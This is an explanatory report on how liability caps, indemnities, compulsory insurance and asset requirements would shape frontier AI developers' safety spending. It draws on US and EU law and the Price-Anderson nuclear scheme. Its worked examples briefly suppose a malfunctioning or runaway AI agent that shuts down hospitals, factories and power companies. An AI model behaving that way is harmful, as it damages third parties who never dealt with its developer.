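# Liability caps and indemnities for catastrophic harm from AI systems

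## Liability, insurance and why catastrophic losses strain both

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm to somebody else. Insurance is a contract in which one company takes on another's possible losses for a fee. Insurance can cover the liability from an ordinary accident. If a factory fire spreads next door, for example, the factory owes its neighbour money and the factory's insurer pays. In a few industries (nuclear power, passenger rail, airlines, space launch), the worst accident could cost more than companies or their insurers were willing to take on, and governments have changed the normal rules for those industries. They use liability caps, which limit the total a party must pay for one accident or class of claims, and indemnities, in which one party promises to pay losses or claims that would otherwise fall on another.

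Some writers on AI policy want similar rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes federal certification of these companies' safety practices. It cites the American cap on nuclear liability as a sign that limited liability can lead firms to accept strict standards voluntarily. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments to a state panel on AI, argues against giving up liability in return for reporting and outside evaluation. Comparing these positions requires a few ideas from law and insurance.

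### What liability does

Liability compensates victims, and the prospect of paying deters carelessness. Weil and Arnold compare it to a carbon price, which makes a polluter pay for damage that would otherwise fall on others. A tax on AI risk would be the closer parallel, but nobody can measure that risk accurately in advance, so they would rather have courts assess the damage afterwards. They also favor liability because it lets a company choose its own precautions, whereas a regulator has to know beforehand which ones work. Their argument depends on the company being able to pay the damages, and after a catastrophe it may not be.

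In most accident cases the victim has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The court decides what is reasonable, regardless of industry custom. As Kierans and colleagues recount, a US court in 1932 faulted a tugboat's owner because the tug had no working radio receiver. This was common practice, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The judge, Learned Hand, later wrote the test as an inequality: a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than P × L, the probability of the accident times the size of the loss. For example, if a safeguard costs $5 million a year and removes a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $10 billion loss, P × L is $10 million a year, so omitting the safeguard is negligent.

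Strict liability applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. A demolition firm whose blast cracks a neighbour's foundations must pay for the repair even if it followed every procedure. The neighbour still has to prove that the blast caused the damage.

The neighbour is also a third party, meaning someone harmed by a company they have no contract with. An AI example would be a hospital that loses its computers to a runaway AI agent from a developer it has never dealt with. A customer can bargain over who bears which risk, or buy elsewhere, but the hospital had no such chance. Weil and Arnold therefore think the case for liability is particularly strong when the victims are third parties.

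### What insurance adds

An insurer charges a premium and agrees to pay claims up to a limit. If the limit is $20 million, a company that loses a $50 million lawsuit gets $20 million from its insurer and has to pay the other $30 million itself.

Insurance works because unrelated accidents average out. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1-in-100 chance per year of a $1 million claim. Their insurer should expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and more than twenty would be very unusual. It can charge each firm a little over $10,000 and keep a modest reserve. More generally, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) says that insurance requires someone who can classify the risks, pool them, and estimate at least roughly how likely and how costly they are.

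Insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. A driver with full theft cover, for example, may not bother to lock the car. Insurers counter this by making customers bear a share of each loss, inspecting them, and charging careless ones more.

All of this depends on liability. Weil and Arnold point out that a company that never expects to pay for harm to others has no reason to insure against it. Requiring it to buy insurance by law would not help much, because premiums are based on expected payouts, not expected harm. A developer that no one could sue would pay very little for insurance, however dangerous its model was.

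### Four devices and one $10 billion loss

Suppose an AI agent malfunctions and shuts down hospitals, factories and power companies, and courts put the harm to third parties at $10 billion. Assume for now that the developer can pay the full amount. Legislators who wanted to reduce what it pays could give it a liability cap, an indemnity, an immunity or a presumption of reasonable care. People often confuse these measures, but they divide the loss differently.

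| Device | Developer pays | Victims collect | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $10 billion | Nobody |
| Cap at $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Victims, $9 billion |
| Government indemnity above $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | Taxpayers, $9 billion |
| Immunity | Nothing | Nothing | Victims, $10 billion |
| Presumption of reasonable care | $10 billion if victims rebut it, otherwise nothing | $10 billion or nothing | Victims, if they fail to rebut it |

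The developer pays $1 billion under either the cap or the indemnity, but victims receive $9 billion less under the cap. Kierans and colleagues make this point about nuclear power, where the cap limits what the industry owes but not the harm. Real schemes often combine a cap with an indemnity, which is probably one reason people confuse the two. An indemnity is also worth only as much as its provider can pay, so a start-up's promise to cover its supplier's $10 billion loss is worth very little.

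Immunity ends a claim without any inquiry into how careful the developer was. Under a presumption, the court assumes that a developer which followed, say, an approved safety standard took reasonable care, but the victims may try to prove otherwise. A presumption therefore lowers the developer's chance of having to pay without reducing the amount it would owe. If the victims of a $10 billion loss have a 30 percent chance of rebutting the presumption, the developer's expected bill is $3 billion, but an insurer has to plan for the full $10 billion because the developer will owe either that or nothing.

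A presumption that nobody may rebut is in effect an immunity. A presumption of reasonable care does not protect a company from strict liability, which applies however careful the company was. "Safe harbour", a common phrase in AI policy, means any legal protection for a company that meets stated conditions. That protection could be a cap, an immunity or a presumption, so a reader can learn very little from the phrase alone about who pays.

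### Why catastrophes are different

Liability compensates victims fully only if the developer can pay. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could pay $10 billion in damages from one year's profits. A developer with $2 billion in assets and insurance combined could not, and its victims would collect at most 20% of their damages. A liability cap of $3 billion would not change what they collect. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable, and it has less reason to spend money preventing losses larger than everything it owns. If the loss were $10 trillion, every company would be judgment-proof.

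Catastrophic risks are also hard to price. Car insurers can set premiums from the huge number of accidents they see each year, but rare disasters leave hardly any record, and a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a developer has gone ten years without a $10 billion accident. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per year, the chance of ten clean years is 99 percent. If the true risk is 1 in 20, it is still about 60 percent. The clean record is consistent with both, yet the premium that would just cover expected losses is $10 million a year at the lower risk and $500 million at the higher. For AI, even ten years of data would cover many different products, because developers replace their models so often.

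If the 1,000 firms all depend on the same AI model, a single fault hits all of them at once. Each firm still has a 1-in-100 chance of a $1 million claim each year, but the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. The average cost is still $10 million a year. However, the insurer now needs access to $1 billion, where about $20 million would have covered nearly any year of separate accidents, and it has to charge for tying that money up.

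Tran observes that private insurers may cover part of the loss from a nuclear accident, but the state often has to step in when losses exceed their limits, sometimes as reinsurer of last resort (the insurer that backs the other insurers). A large AI accident could be harder to handle because it could affect many countries at once. Tran expects disputes over which courts have jurisdiction and which country's law applies, and expects standards of compensation to differ between countries.

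### Current law in the United States

The United States has no special liability regime for catastrophic AI harm. Ordinary negligence and product liability law apply, mostly at the state level, though legislators have proposed bills that would change this. Courts have not yet applied either to an AI accident with losses anywhere near $10 billion, so any account of how such a case would go is partly a guess.

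In a negligence suit, the victims would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their losses. The developer could answer that it followed good safety practice. Weil and Arnold accept that compliance already counts as evidence of reasonable care. But it is not conclusive, as the tugboat case shows. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, may also carry legal weight against a company that ignored them.

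Product liability looks more promising for victims because it is strict in principle. But American courts have not settled whether a model that people use over the internet is a product or a service. For claims about bad design, courts in many states also consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is a test much like negligence. Businesses that lost only money, with no injury or physical damage, generally cannot recover it in tort, and such losses could make up most of the total in the $10 billion example.

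### Current law in the European Union

Europe has moved further towards strict liability, mainly through the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its national law, while ten other countries had published drafts. The law firm adds that a substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules, which matters for AI systems that developers keep changing after release.

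The European Union's new directive treats software as a product, including software accessed through the cloud, and its recitals (the explanatory clauses at the front) treat the provider of an AI system as the manufacturer. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. Proving the defect or the link could still be hopeless when the product is a neural network, so a court must presume either or both if proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely. The Council of the European Union's text gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer may rebut this presumption, but it helps victims, unlike a presumption of reasonable care.

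The directive excludes many of the losses a catastrophe would cause. Only natural persons can claim, so the hospitals and factories in the example would get nothing. It does not cover property that people use exclusively for work, and purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability. If $2 billion of the $10 billion loss came from deaths, injuries and wrecked homes, and $8 billion from lost business, the directive would cover at most $2 billion.

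Even harm that the directive covers might go uncompensated. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. Frontier developers could plausibly use this defence, because their models sometimes behave in ways that surprise the people who trained them. Jones Day reports that Finland's draft leaves the defence out, while Germany's and Sweden's keep it. A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the directive could exclude damage a model did during internal testing. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may set up a compensation scheme but don't have to.

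National law covers whatever the directive leaves out, and it often requires victims to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the proposal would have reduced the evidence that claimants need, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under specific conditions. The Commission withdrew it on 6 October 2025, after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree.

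The European Parliament returned to the argument in a debate on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act, and that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted one that also covers testing and development. The Commission defended the withdrawal, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. This is a weak answer about compensation, because the AI Act sets duties that companies must meet before anything goes wrong. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Ganado Advocates, 2026) explains that liability itself remains largely a matter for national laws.

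The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) allowed member states to limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, as long as the limit was at least 70 million ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro). The new directive removes that option, and its Article 15 requires member states to ensure that neither a contract nor national law limits what a manufacturer owes an injured person. No EU country acting alone could therefore cap a frontier developer's liability under the directive. A cap would take new EU legislation, perhaps modelled on the directive's existing exclusion for nuclear accidents covered by international conventions. Article 15 does not protect claims outside the directive, such as the $8 billion of lost business, so national legislators have more freedom to cap those.

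## How a liability cap changes what a developer spends on safety

Some liability caps create moral hazard by making developers less careful. But a judgment-proof developer, one that could owe more in damages than it can pay, can lose only its assets, so a cap above their value doesn't weaken its incentive to take care. Combined with compulsory insurance, such a cap can make the developer more careful.

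### The judgment-proof model

Learned Hand's test determines whether one precaution is worth its cost, and economists extend it to a whole safety budget. In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), an accident would cause a loss of 100. Its probability is 15 percent with no care, 10 percent with moderate care (which costs 3) and 8 percent with high care (which costs 6). Moderate care is best because it costs 3 and reduces expected losses by 5, whereas high care costs another 3 and reduces them by only 2 more. A company with no liability takes no care, because spending on care saves it nothing. Under strict liability it pays for every loss it causes, so the cheapest choice for the company is also the cheapest for society.

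This works only if the company can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens when it can't. The company chooses its safety spending x to minimise

x + p(x) × min(L, K)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, L is the loss, and K is the most that the company can be made to pay. The company counts whichever of L and K is smaller. Someone with $30,000, for example, treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Shavell proved that under strict liability care rises with assets, and that it falls to zero if the assets are low enough. In his model K is the company's assets. A legal cap enters the formula in the same way, so K is the cap or what the company can pay, whichever is lower.

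### A $100 billion accident

Suppose an AI accident would cost third parties $100 billion. With no safety spending, the chance of the accident is 1 percent a year, and each extra $139 million or so of yearly spending halves it. The yearly chance is then p(x) = 1% × exp(−x/200), where x is yearly safety spending in millions of dollars. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real curve.

The developer keeps spending until the last $1 million saves it exactly $1 million in expected damages. Setting the derivative of x + p(x)K to zero gives p(x)K = 200, so x = 200 × ln(K / $20 billion). If K is $20 billion or less, the developer spends nothing.

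| The most the developer can be made to pay | Safety spending per year | Chance of accident per year | Expected uncovered loss per year | Developer's yearly cost | Society's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (full exposure) | $322 million | 0.20% | $0 | $522 million | $522 million |
| $40 billion (its assets, with no cap or insurance) | $139 million | 0.50% | $300 million | $339 million | $639 million |
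| $60 billion (a cap, fully insured at premiums that track safety spending) | $220 million | 0.33% | $133 million | $420 million | $553 million |
| $20 billion (a cap) | $0 | 1.00% | $800 million | $200 million | $1,000 million |

The developer's cost is its safety spending plus the damages or premiums it expects to pay. Society's cost is the developer's cost plus the uncovered loss, which is the part of the damage that neither the developer nor its insurer pays, multiplied by the chance of the accident.

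If an accident bankrupts a company, it would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so safety effectively costs it slightly less than the amount it spends. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this effect is smaller when accidents are less likely. It hardly matters here, adding less than $1 million to safety spending for the developer with $40 billion.

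### Which caps help and which do harm

A developer with $40 billion in assets and unlimited liability would owe the full $100 billion but go bankrupt after paying the first $40 billion, so it spends $139 million on safety when $322 million would be best. A $60 billion cap alone would not change this, because the developer still couldn't pay more than $40 billion. If the law also requires the developer to prove that it could pay the $60 billion, it has to insure at least the missing $20 billion. If the insurer charges less when the developer takes more care, the developer acts as if it had $60 billion of its own at stake and spends $220 million on safety.

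The improvement comes from the insurance. It has to be compulsory because it raises the developer's yearly cost by $81 million, which the developer would not choose to pay. Requiring coverage for the full $100 billion would be better still if that much insurance were available. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance commercially, so a developer with $40 billion of its own could just about cover $60 billion. The best argument for the cap is that it makes the insurance requirement possible to meet.

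The same cap would lead a richer developer to spend less on safety. Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. A company that rich could pay the whole $100 billion, so without a cap it would spend $322 million on safety. The $60 billion cap lowers that spending to $220 million and raises the chance of an accident from 0.20 to 0.33 percent. A single cap for the whole industry could therefore make smaller developers safer but the largest ones more dangerous.

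Legislators could instead set each developer's cap above what that developer can pay, but they would have to watch for companies that make themselves look poor. Shavell observes that firms can sometimes shield their assets from liability. A large technology company could do this by moving its AI work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

Under the $20 billion cap, a developer that could pay more than that has nothing to gain financially from spending on safety. The first $1 million of safety spending lowers the chance of an accident by 0.005 percentage points, which reduces expected liability by $1 million for a company that can lose $20 billion. The first million therefore only breaks even, and each later million reduces expected liability by less than $1 million.

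### Negligence changes the numbers

The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a developer can avoid liability by taking reasonable care, which in this example means spending $322 million. A developer with $40 billion in assets would choose to do so, because spending less and risking damages would cost it $339 million a year. Shavell proved that this can happen whenever assets are somewhat below the possible loss. In this example, it happens when assets exceed about $37 billion.

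A low cap then does even more harm. With a $20 billion cap, carelessness costs the developer $200 million a year and care costs it $322 million, so the cap reduces its safety spending from $322 million to nothing. Victims also collect nothing if a careful developer has an accident, which leaves an uncovered loss of $200 million a year.

This depends on courts knowing the right amount of care and developers knowing what courts will demand, and neither seems likely for AI any time soon. Theory also hasn't settled whether strict liability or negligence leads to more care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article than Shavell's similarly titled one, finds that strict liability does when precautions cost money.

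### If the premium does not depend on care

Now suppose the insurer can't tell how careful each developer is and charges them all the same. With a $60 billion cap and a policy that pays from the first dollar, the developer loses nothing in an accident. It therefore spends nothing on safety, the chance of an accident rises to 1 percent, and the expected uncovered loss is $400 million a year. This is worse than having no cap and no insurance, because the developer then had its own $40 billion to lose. Shavell's 1986 article includes the general result that compulsory full insurance leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe care, and to none if they can't.

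A policy that pays only after the developer's own $40 billion is gone reduces safety spending much less. The developer still loses everything in an accident. Paying the premium of about $100 million leaves it with slightly less to lose, which lowers its safety spending by only about half a million dollars. The policy no longer improves safety, but victims can still collect $60 billion, and the expected uncovered loss falls from $300 million to $200 million. Trout reports that Gabriel Weil prefers this kind of cover for AI developers.

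So a lot depends on what insurers can verify. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they currently can't verify whether their customers have the risk controls they claim to have.

If insurers remain unable to observe how much care developers take, legislators could require developers to hold enough assets to pay for the harm themselves. Shavell's 2005 article showed that a minimum asset requirement can work better than compulsory insurance in this situation, because a company with its own money at stake doesn't need to be watched. A developer with $60 billion in assets would spend $220 million on safety without an insurer. But a $60 billion minimum would shut out every developer with less, including some whose products are worth the risk.

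### Precautions that limit the damage

In the example, safety spending makes accidents less likely but not smaller. Some precautions instead limit the harm an accident does without making one less likely. For example, a developer might restrict how many hospitals and power companies one model can reach, or build a way to shut down every copy at once.

Suppose such a measure would cut an accident's damage from $100 billion to $60 billion. If the chance of an accident is 0.50 percent a year, the measure would save society an average of $200 million a year. A developer with $40 billion in assets has no financial reason to pay for it, because the developer would lose $40 billion either way. The insured $60 billion cap doesn't help, because the developer and its insurer would owe $60 billion with or without the measure. Any cap removes the financial reason to prevent damage above it.

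In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh reworked Shavell's 2005 model for accidents of this kind. They found that banning judgment-proof parties from the activity completely can be the best policy. A regulator could also require the shutdown system.

### How much to do, as well as how carefully

A driver can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. Economists call how carefully someone drives the level of care, and how much they drive the activity level. For an AI developer, the activity level might be the number of models it releases or the number of agents it runs with access to outside systems.

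Liability affects both how careful a company is and whether it takes on a risky activity at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility deciding whether to build a nuclear plant or a coal plant. If it owns $100 million and an accident could cost billions, it may build the nuclear plant even though the risk outweighs the savings. Safety rules would not fix this, because a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the accidents that happen anyway.

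The last two columns of the table show the same problem in the decision to release a system. A developer with $40 billion and no insurance will release a system that earns more than $339 million a year, although running it costs society $639 million. It would therefore release a system that earns $450 million, leaving society $189 million a year worse off. Under the insured $60 billion cap, a system must earn $420 million before the developer will release it, and running it costs society $553 million, so the developer will release fewer systems that cost society more than they earn. Under the $20 billion cap, it will release any system that earns more than $200 million, although running it costs society $1 billion.

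This assumes that the developer's earnings measure everything the system is worth. If the public benefits in ways the developer can't charge for, some of those releases are good for society after all.

### Is there any point in a cap above $200 billion?

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a capped scheme for frontier developers, modelled on the one for nuclear power. He answers the moral hazard objection with the argument given above, that solvency already limits liability, so a cap well above what developers can pay, together with compulsory insurance, is an improvement. He also thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably lower activity without leading to more care, though he gives no data or model for this.

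In the $100 billion example, a cap above $100 billion has no effect. Suppose instead that the loss is $1 trillion, the curve for safety spending is the same, and, for the sake of argument, the developer or its insurers could pay whatever the law demands. With a $200 billion cap, the developer spends $461 million on safety and the chance of an accident is 0.10 percent. With no cap, it spends $782 million and the chance is 0.02 percent. Trout is wrong on this curve, because lifting the cap removes four-fifths of the remaining risk.

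He would be right if safety spending stopped reducing risk beyond some point. Suppose nobody knows how to get the risk below 0.10 percent at any price. Then the developer spends $461 million with or without a cap, but its total yearly cost is $661 million with the cap and $1.46 billion without it. A system that earns $1 billion a year would be released only under the cap. Such a limit is plausible for AI, because developers may not be able to buy a solution that researchers haven't found.

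But this is a weak argument for the cap. In that case the system costs society $1.46 billion a year, and if it is worth only $1 billion, nobody should release it, so lower activity is the right result. Trout therefore needs his further claim that frontier AI has large benefits for people other than its developers. If the system brought the public another $600 million a year, it would be worth releasing, but full liability would still stop it. The government could also address that by paying developers for the public benefits, which would not leave victims with $800 billion of uncovered losses.

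Raising a liability cap beyond what developers can pay has no effect in practice. If commercial insurance covers at most $20 billion, a $200 billion cap fully affects only companies with at least $180 billion of their own.

### Developers that underestimate the risk

The analysis so far applies to a developer that knows the true odds of a catastrophe. Trout argues that the leading developers are probably the ones that underestimate those odds most, because companies that see less danger invest more and move faster. This is a version of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize's value.

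Suppose the true chance of an accident without safety spending is 1 percent a year, but the developer believes it is 0.1 percent. Under unlimited liability for the $100 billion loss, it expects the first $1 million of safety spending to save only $500,000, so it spends nothing. Now suppose the $60 billion cap applies and the developer must insure its liability from the first dollar with an insurer that knows the true odds. Once the developer sees that its premium falls as it spends more on safety, it will spend $220 million, even if it doesn't believe the insurer's estimate.

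This is a strong argument for compulsory insurance, and Trout presents it as one, but the cap does not contribute to the increase in safety spending. An uninsured developer that underestimates the risk by half and can afford the full loss would spend $183 million on safety with no cap and $81 million with a $60 billion cap.

The correction is also much weaker if the policy starts only after the developer's first $40 billion. The developer applies its own optimistic odds to that $40 billion, and the premium reflects the true odds only for the last $20 billion, so it spends $36 million on safety. Cover from the first dollar is therefore best when developers are overconfident and insurers can observe care, while cover that starts after the developer's assets is safer when insurers can't. The correction also works only if the insurer knows more than the developer does. Trout's partial answer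 is that insurers usually charge extra when they are unsure, so they are less likely to make the same optimistic mistake.

### Courts and rivals

A developer pays only if a court finds that its system caused the harm. If victims have a 50 percent chance of proving this, the developer's expected liability is half of what it would be at each exposure in the table. Safety spending falls from $322 million to $183 million with full exposure, and from $220 million to $81 million under the insured $60 billion cap. The uninsured developer with $40 billion spends nothing. Developers can also try to lower victims' chance of winning. In a companion paper, Trout (2024) suggests that a liable company may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that developers share one another's unpaid damages, but accepts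 that this would do little if courts rarely found anyone liable.

Competition can reduce safety spending just as much. Friedman argues that a developer risks falling behind its rivals if it moves money and computing power from new capabilities to safety and they don't. If each dollar spent on safety also loses the developer a dollar of business, safety costs twice as much, and spending falls to the same $183 million, $81 million and zero. Insurance corrects a developer's mistake about the risk, but it can't correct the effect of competition, which doesn't come from a mistake. A premium high enough to offset the lost business would have to exceed the expected damages.

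Evidence from other industries suggests that the basic model correctly predicts the direction of the effect. Trout reports that studies of environmental liability found strong signs that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm, and that compulsory insurance can help. In 2024 he thought this was the main problem with frontier AI, but he no longer does. He now calls the model "quite simplistic" because it includes only a company's current assets and leaves out its future profits and everything its founders care about besides money.

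Future profits could make a developer more careful than the table shows. A company with $40 billion in assets and much larger expected profits has a good reason to avoid bankruptcy, and investors might give it the money to pay a $100 billion judgment. A cap weakens this motive because it makes the company more likely to survive an accident. But Trout thinks start-ups worry less about an unlikely disaster than about falling behind their competitors, which could put them out of business within a few years.

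He asks readers to imagine that Sam Altman's OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He doubts that either man would act very differently. This is a guess about two people, but if it is right, a low cap would harm safety less than the table suggests, and a high cap would improve it less. Victims would still bear any losses above the cap.

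## Nuclear power: strict liability, a cap and layered funds

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry would pay for one reactor accident to about $16.3 billion. In return, reactor owners must carry insurance, help pay for accidents at one another's plants, and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) recounts that supporters of commercial nuclear power argued from the beginning that utilities and their suppliers would need a limit on liability. Trout modelled his scheme for frontier AI on the Act.

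### From government money to the industry's own

In 1957 private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million. Congress added a government indemnity of $500 million and capped liability for one accident at the total, $560 million. Taxpayers therefore backed almost 90 percent of the money, for a small fee. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* sets that fee at $30 a year per megawatt of thermal capacity, so a 3,000-megawatt reactor would owe $90,000 a year for the full $500 million of protection.

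*Public Law 94-197* (U.S. Congress, 1975) began the "phaseout of governmental indemnity" named in its title. It replaced the indemnity with retrospective premiums, which every reactor owner owes only after an accident too large for private insurance. An owner initially owed at most $5 million per reactor, and the government's share shrank as the industry's money grew. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), dates the end of that share to November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence. With 80 reactors, premiums of $5 million each plus $160 million of private insurance equalled the $560 million liability cap.

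From then on, the cap could rise with the industry's contributions. Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and to $95.8 million in 2005. Inflation adjustments have since brought it to about $158 million.

Small reactors are still under something close to the 1957 arrangement. The owner of a reactor with less than 100 megawatts of electric capacity needs at most $74 million of private insurance, and the government pays for damage above that amount, up to a total of $560 million. Liability is capped at that total, which has not changed since 1957. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, which a single $74 million policy would cover.

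The Department of Energy also indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear sites, for up to $16.6 billion per accident. These contractors pay none of the damages, so the law relies on fines to keep them careful, and on criminal penalties for staff who knowingly break safety rules.

### What a reactor owner must buy

The owner of each site with a large reactor must carry as much private liability insurance as is available on reasonable terms, currently $500 million. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. At that price, and ignoring expenses, insurers would break even if they paid out the full $500 million for a site once in about 450 years. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool whose member companies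 share the risk, provides all of this insurance.

The owners of all the large reactors share any loss above $500 million, each paying the same amount per reactor, up to about $158 million. A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe about $3.2 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

The second layer holds no money until an accident happens, so the NRC needs assurance that owners will pay. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* requires each owner to show every year that it could pay, for example with a surety bond, a letter of credit, or accounts showing that it could raise the cash within three months. Its *Appendix I* contains a model policy for collecting the premiums. Under this policy, the insurers estimate the losses, give every owner at least 60 days to pay, keep the money separate from their own, and revise the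 estimate at least once a year. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay in its place and take a lien on all the owner's property. If the owner could repay the NRC but doesn't, the NRC can suspend its licence.

### The layers today, and two accidents

The Congressional Research Service counted 95 reactors in the pool in February 2025. At $158.0 million each, they would contribute $15.0 billion, and the site's own insurance brings the total to $15.5 billion. The NRC's figure of "more than $16 billion" also includes a 5 percent surcharge on the premiums, which owners owe if claims and legal costs exceed the two layers. The surcharge adds $7.9 million per reactor, or about $750 million across the pool, which raises the total to $16.3 billion.

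The regulations in force in July 2026 contained the same amounts. The cap also rises or falls by about $166 million for each reactor that joins or leaves the pool. The pool's 95 reactors are 94 operating reactors and San Onofre Unit 1, a closed reactor in California that still participates.

The table shows how the layers would apply to a $5 billion accident and a $30 billion accident, each involving a single reactor. It excludes legal costs.

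| Source of money | $5 billion accident | $30 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | $4.5 billion ($47 million per reactor) | $15.0 billion ($158 million per reactor) |
| Surcharge | Nothing | $0.75 billion ($7.9 million per reactor) |
| Loss above the cap | Nothing | $13.7 billion |
| Time to collect the premiums | 2 years | 7 years |

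The premiums come in slowly because an owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor per year for one accident, or about $2.3 billion a year across the industry. If claims come due faster than the premiums come in, the NRC can ask Congress for an advance, to be repaid with interest from later premiums.

The owner of the damaged reactor pays for very little of the harm to the public. In the $5 billion accident, its insurers pay $500 million, and it owes $47 million per reactor, the same as every other owner. Each dollar of harm beyond the first $500 million costs the owner of a single reactor about one cent, and each dollar above the cap costs it nothing. Sharing losses therefore weakens the owner's incentive much more than the cap does, and abolishing the cap but keeping the pool would barely change that incentive.

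The pool gives owners a reason to worry about the safety of one another's plants, because each could owe $166 million per reactor for another owner's mistake. Insurers and an industry body also inspect the plants.

### When the money runs out

Nobody has promised to pay the last $13.7 billion of the $30 billion accident. The NRC's indemnity for large reactors effectively ended in 1982, leaving only a procedure for damages above the cap, although the Congressional Research Service describes the NRC as indemnifying owners against such damages.

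Once a federal court finds that claims may exceed the cap, payments beyond 15 percent of the cap (about $2.4 billion) need the court's approval. The court adopts a plan that ranks the claims and reserves money for illnesses that appear years later. Within 90 days of the finding, the President must send Congress an estimate of the excess losses, suggestions for raising the money, and at least one plan to compensate every valid claim. Senate rules limit debate on the President's plan to ten hours. The U.S. Code commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation to the public".

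The law doesn't specify where the funds would come from. Congress could use general taxes, or it could impose another levy on the reactor owners, which the law expressly leaves open. It could also vote for less than the full amount. If it voted for nothing, victims would share $16.3 billion and receive 54 cents on the dollar on average. Most couldn't claim on their own insurance either, because American property insurance excludes nuclear accidents.

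### Strict liability with a trigger

Price-Anderson imposes strict liability for only some nuclear accidents. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-645* (1966) introduced a waiver of defences that applies only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC uses a two-part test to decide whether an accident qualifies.

The accident must first have released a substantial amount of radiation beyond the site. A dose of more than 20 rems to the whole body of one person offsite would be enough, and so would a set level of contamination on neighbouring land. It must also have done substantial damage, which can mean any of the following:

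- five or more people offsite dead or in hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury
- damage of $2.5 million to one person, or $5 million in total
- damage of at least $5,000 to each of 50 or more people, and at least $1 million in total

If the accident qualifies, defendants cannot argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was careless. They also lose any immunity they had as charities or public bodies. They cannot object that a claim is too late if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Victims still have to prove their losses and show that the accident caused them. The cause could be very hard to prove for someone who develops cancer 15 years later, since cancer has many other causes.

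If the accident doesn't qualify, victims must sue under ordinary state law, where they may have to prove negligence. The NRC decided that even Three Mile Island, the worst American reactor accident, did not qualify, because too little radiation had left the site.

### When a supplier is at fault

If a defective valve caused the accident, American law lets victims sue the company that made it. However, the standard policy for a reactor site insures anyone legally responsible for the damage, except the federal government. The same insurance and pool therefore cover both the valve maker's liability and the owner's, and the same cap protects both companies.

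Lawyers call this economic channelling, because several companies can be liable but one set of funds pays. Most other countries with nuclear power use legal channelling, which makes the operator the only company that victims can sue. Suppliers prefer legal channelling because it protects them from lawsuits as well as from the cost.

Both kinds make better use of scarce insurance. If insurers can offer only $500 million of cover for a site, splitting it among the operator, the reactor designer and dozens of parts makers would be wasteful, because only one of them may be at fault. But suppliers have less to lose from selling a defective part, unless their contract with the operator makes them pay for it.

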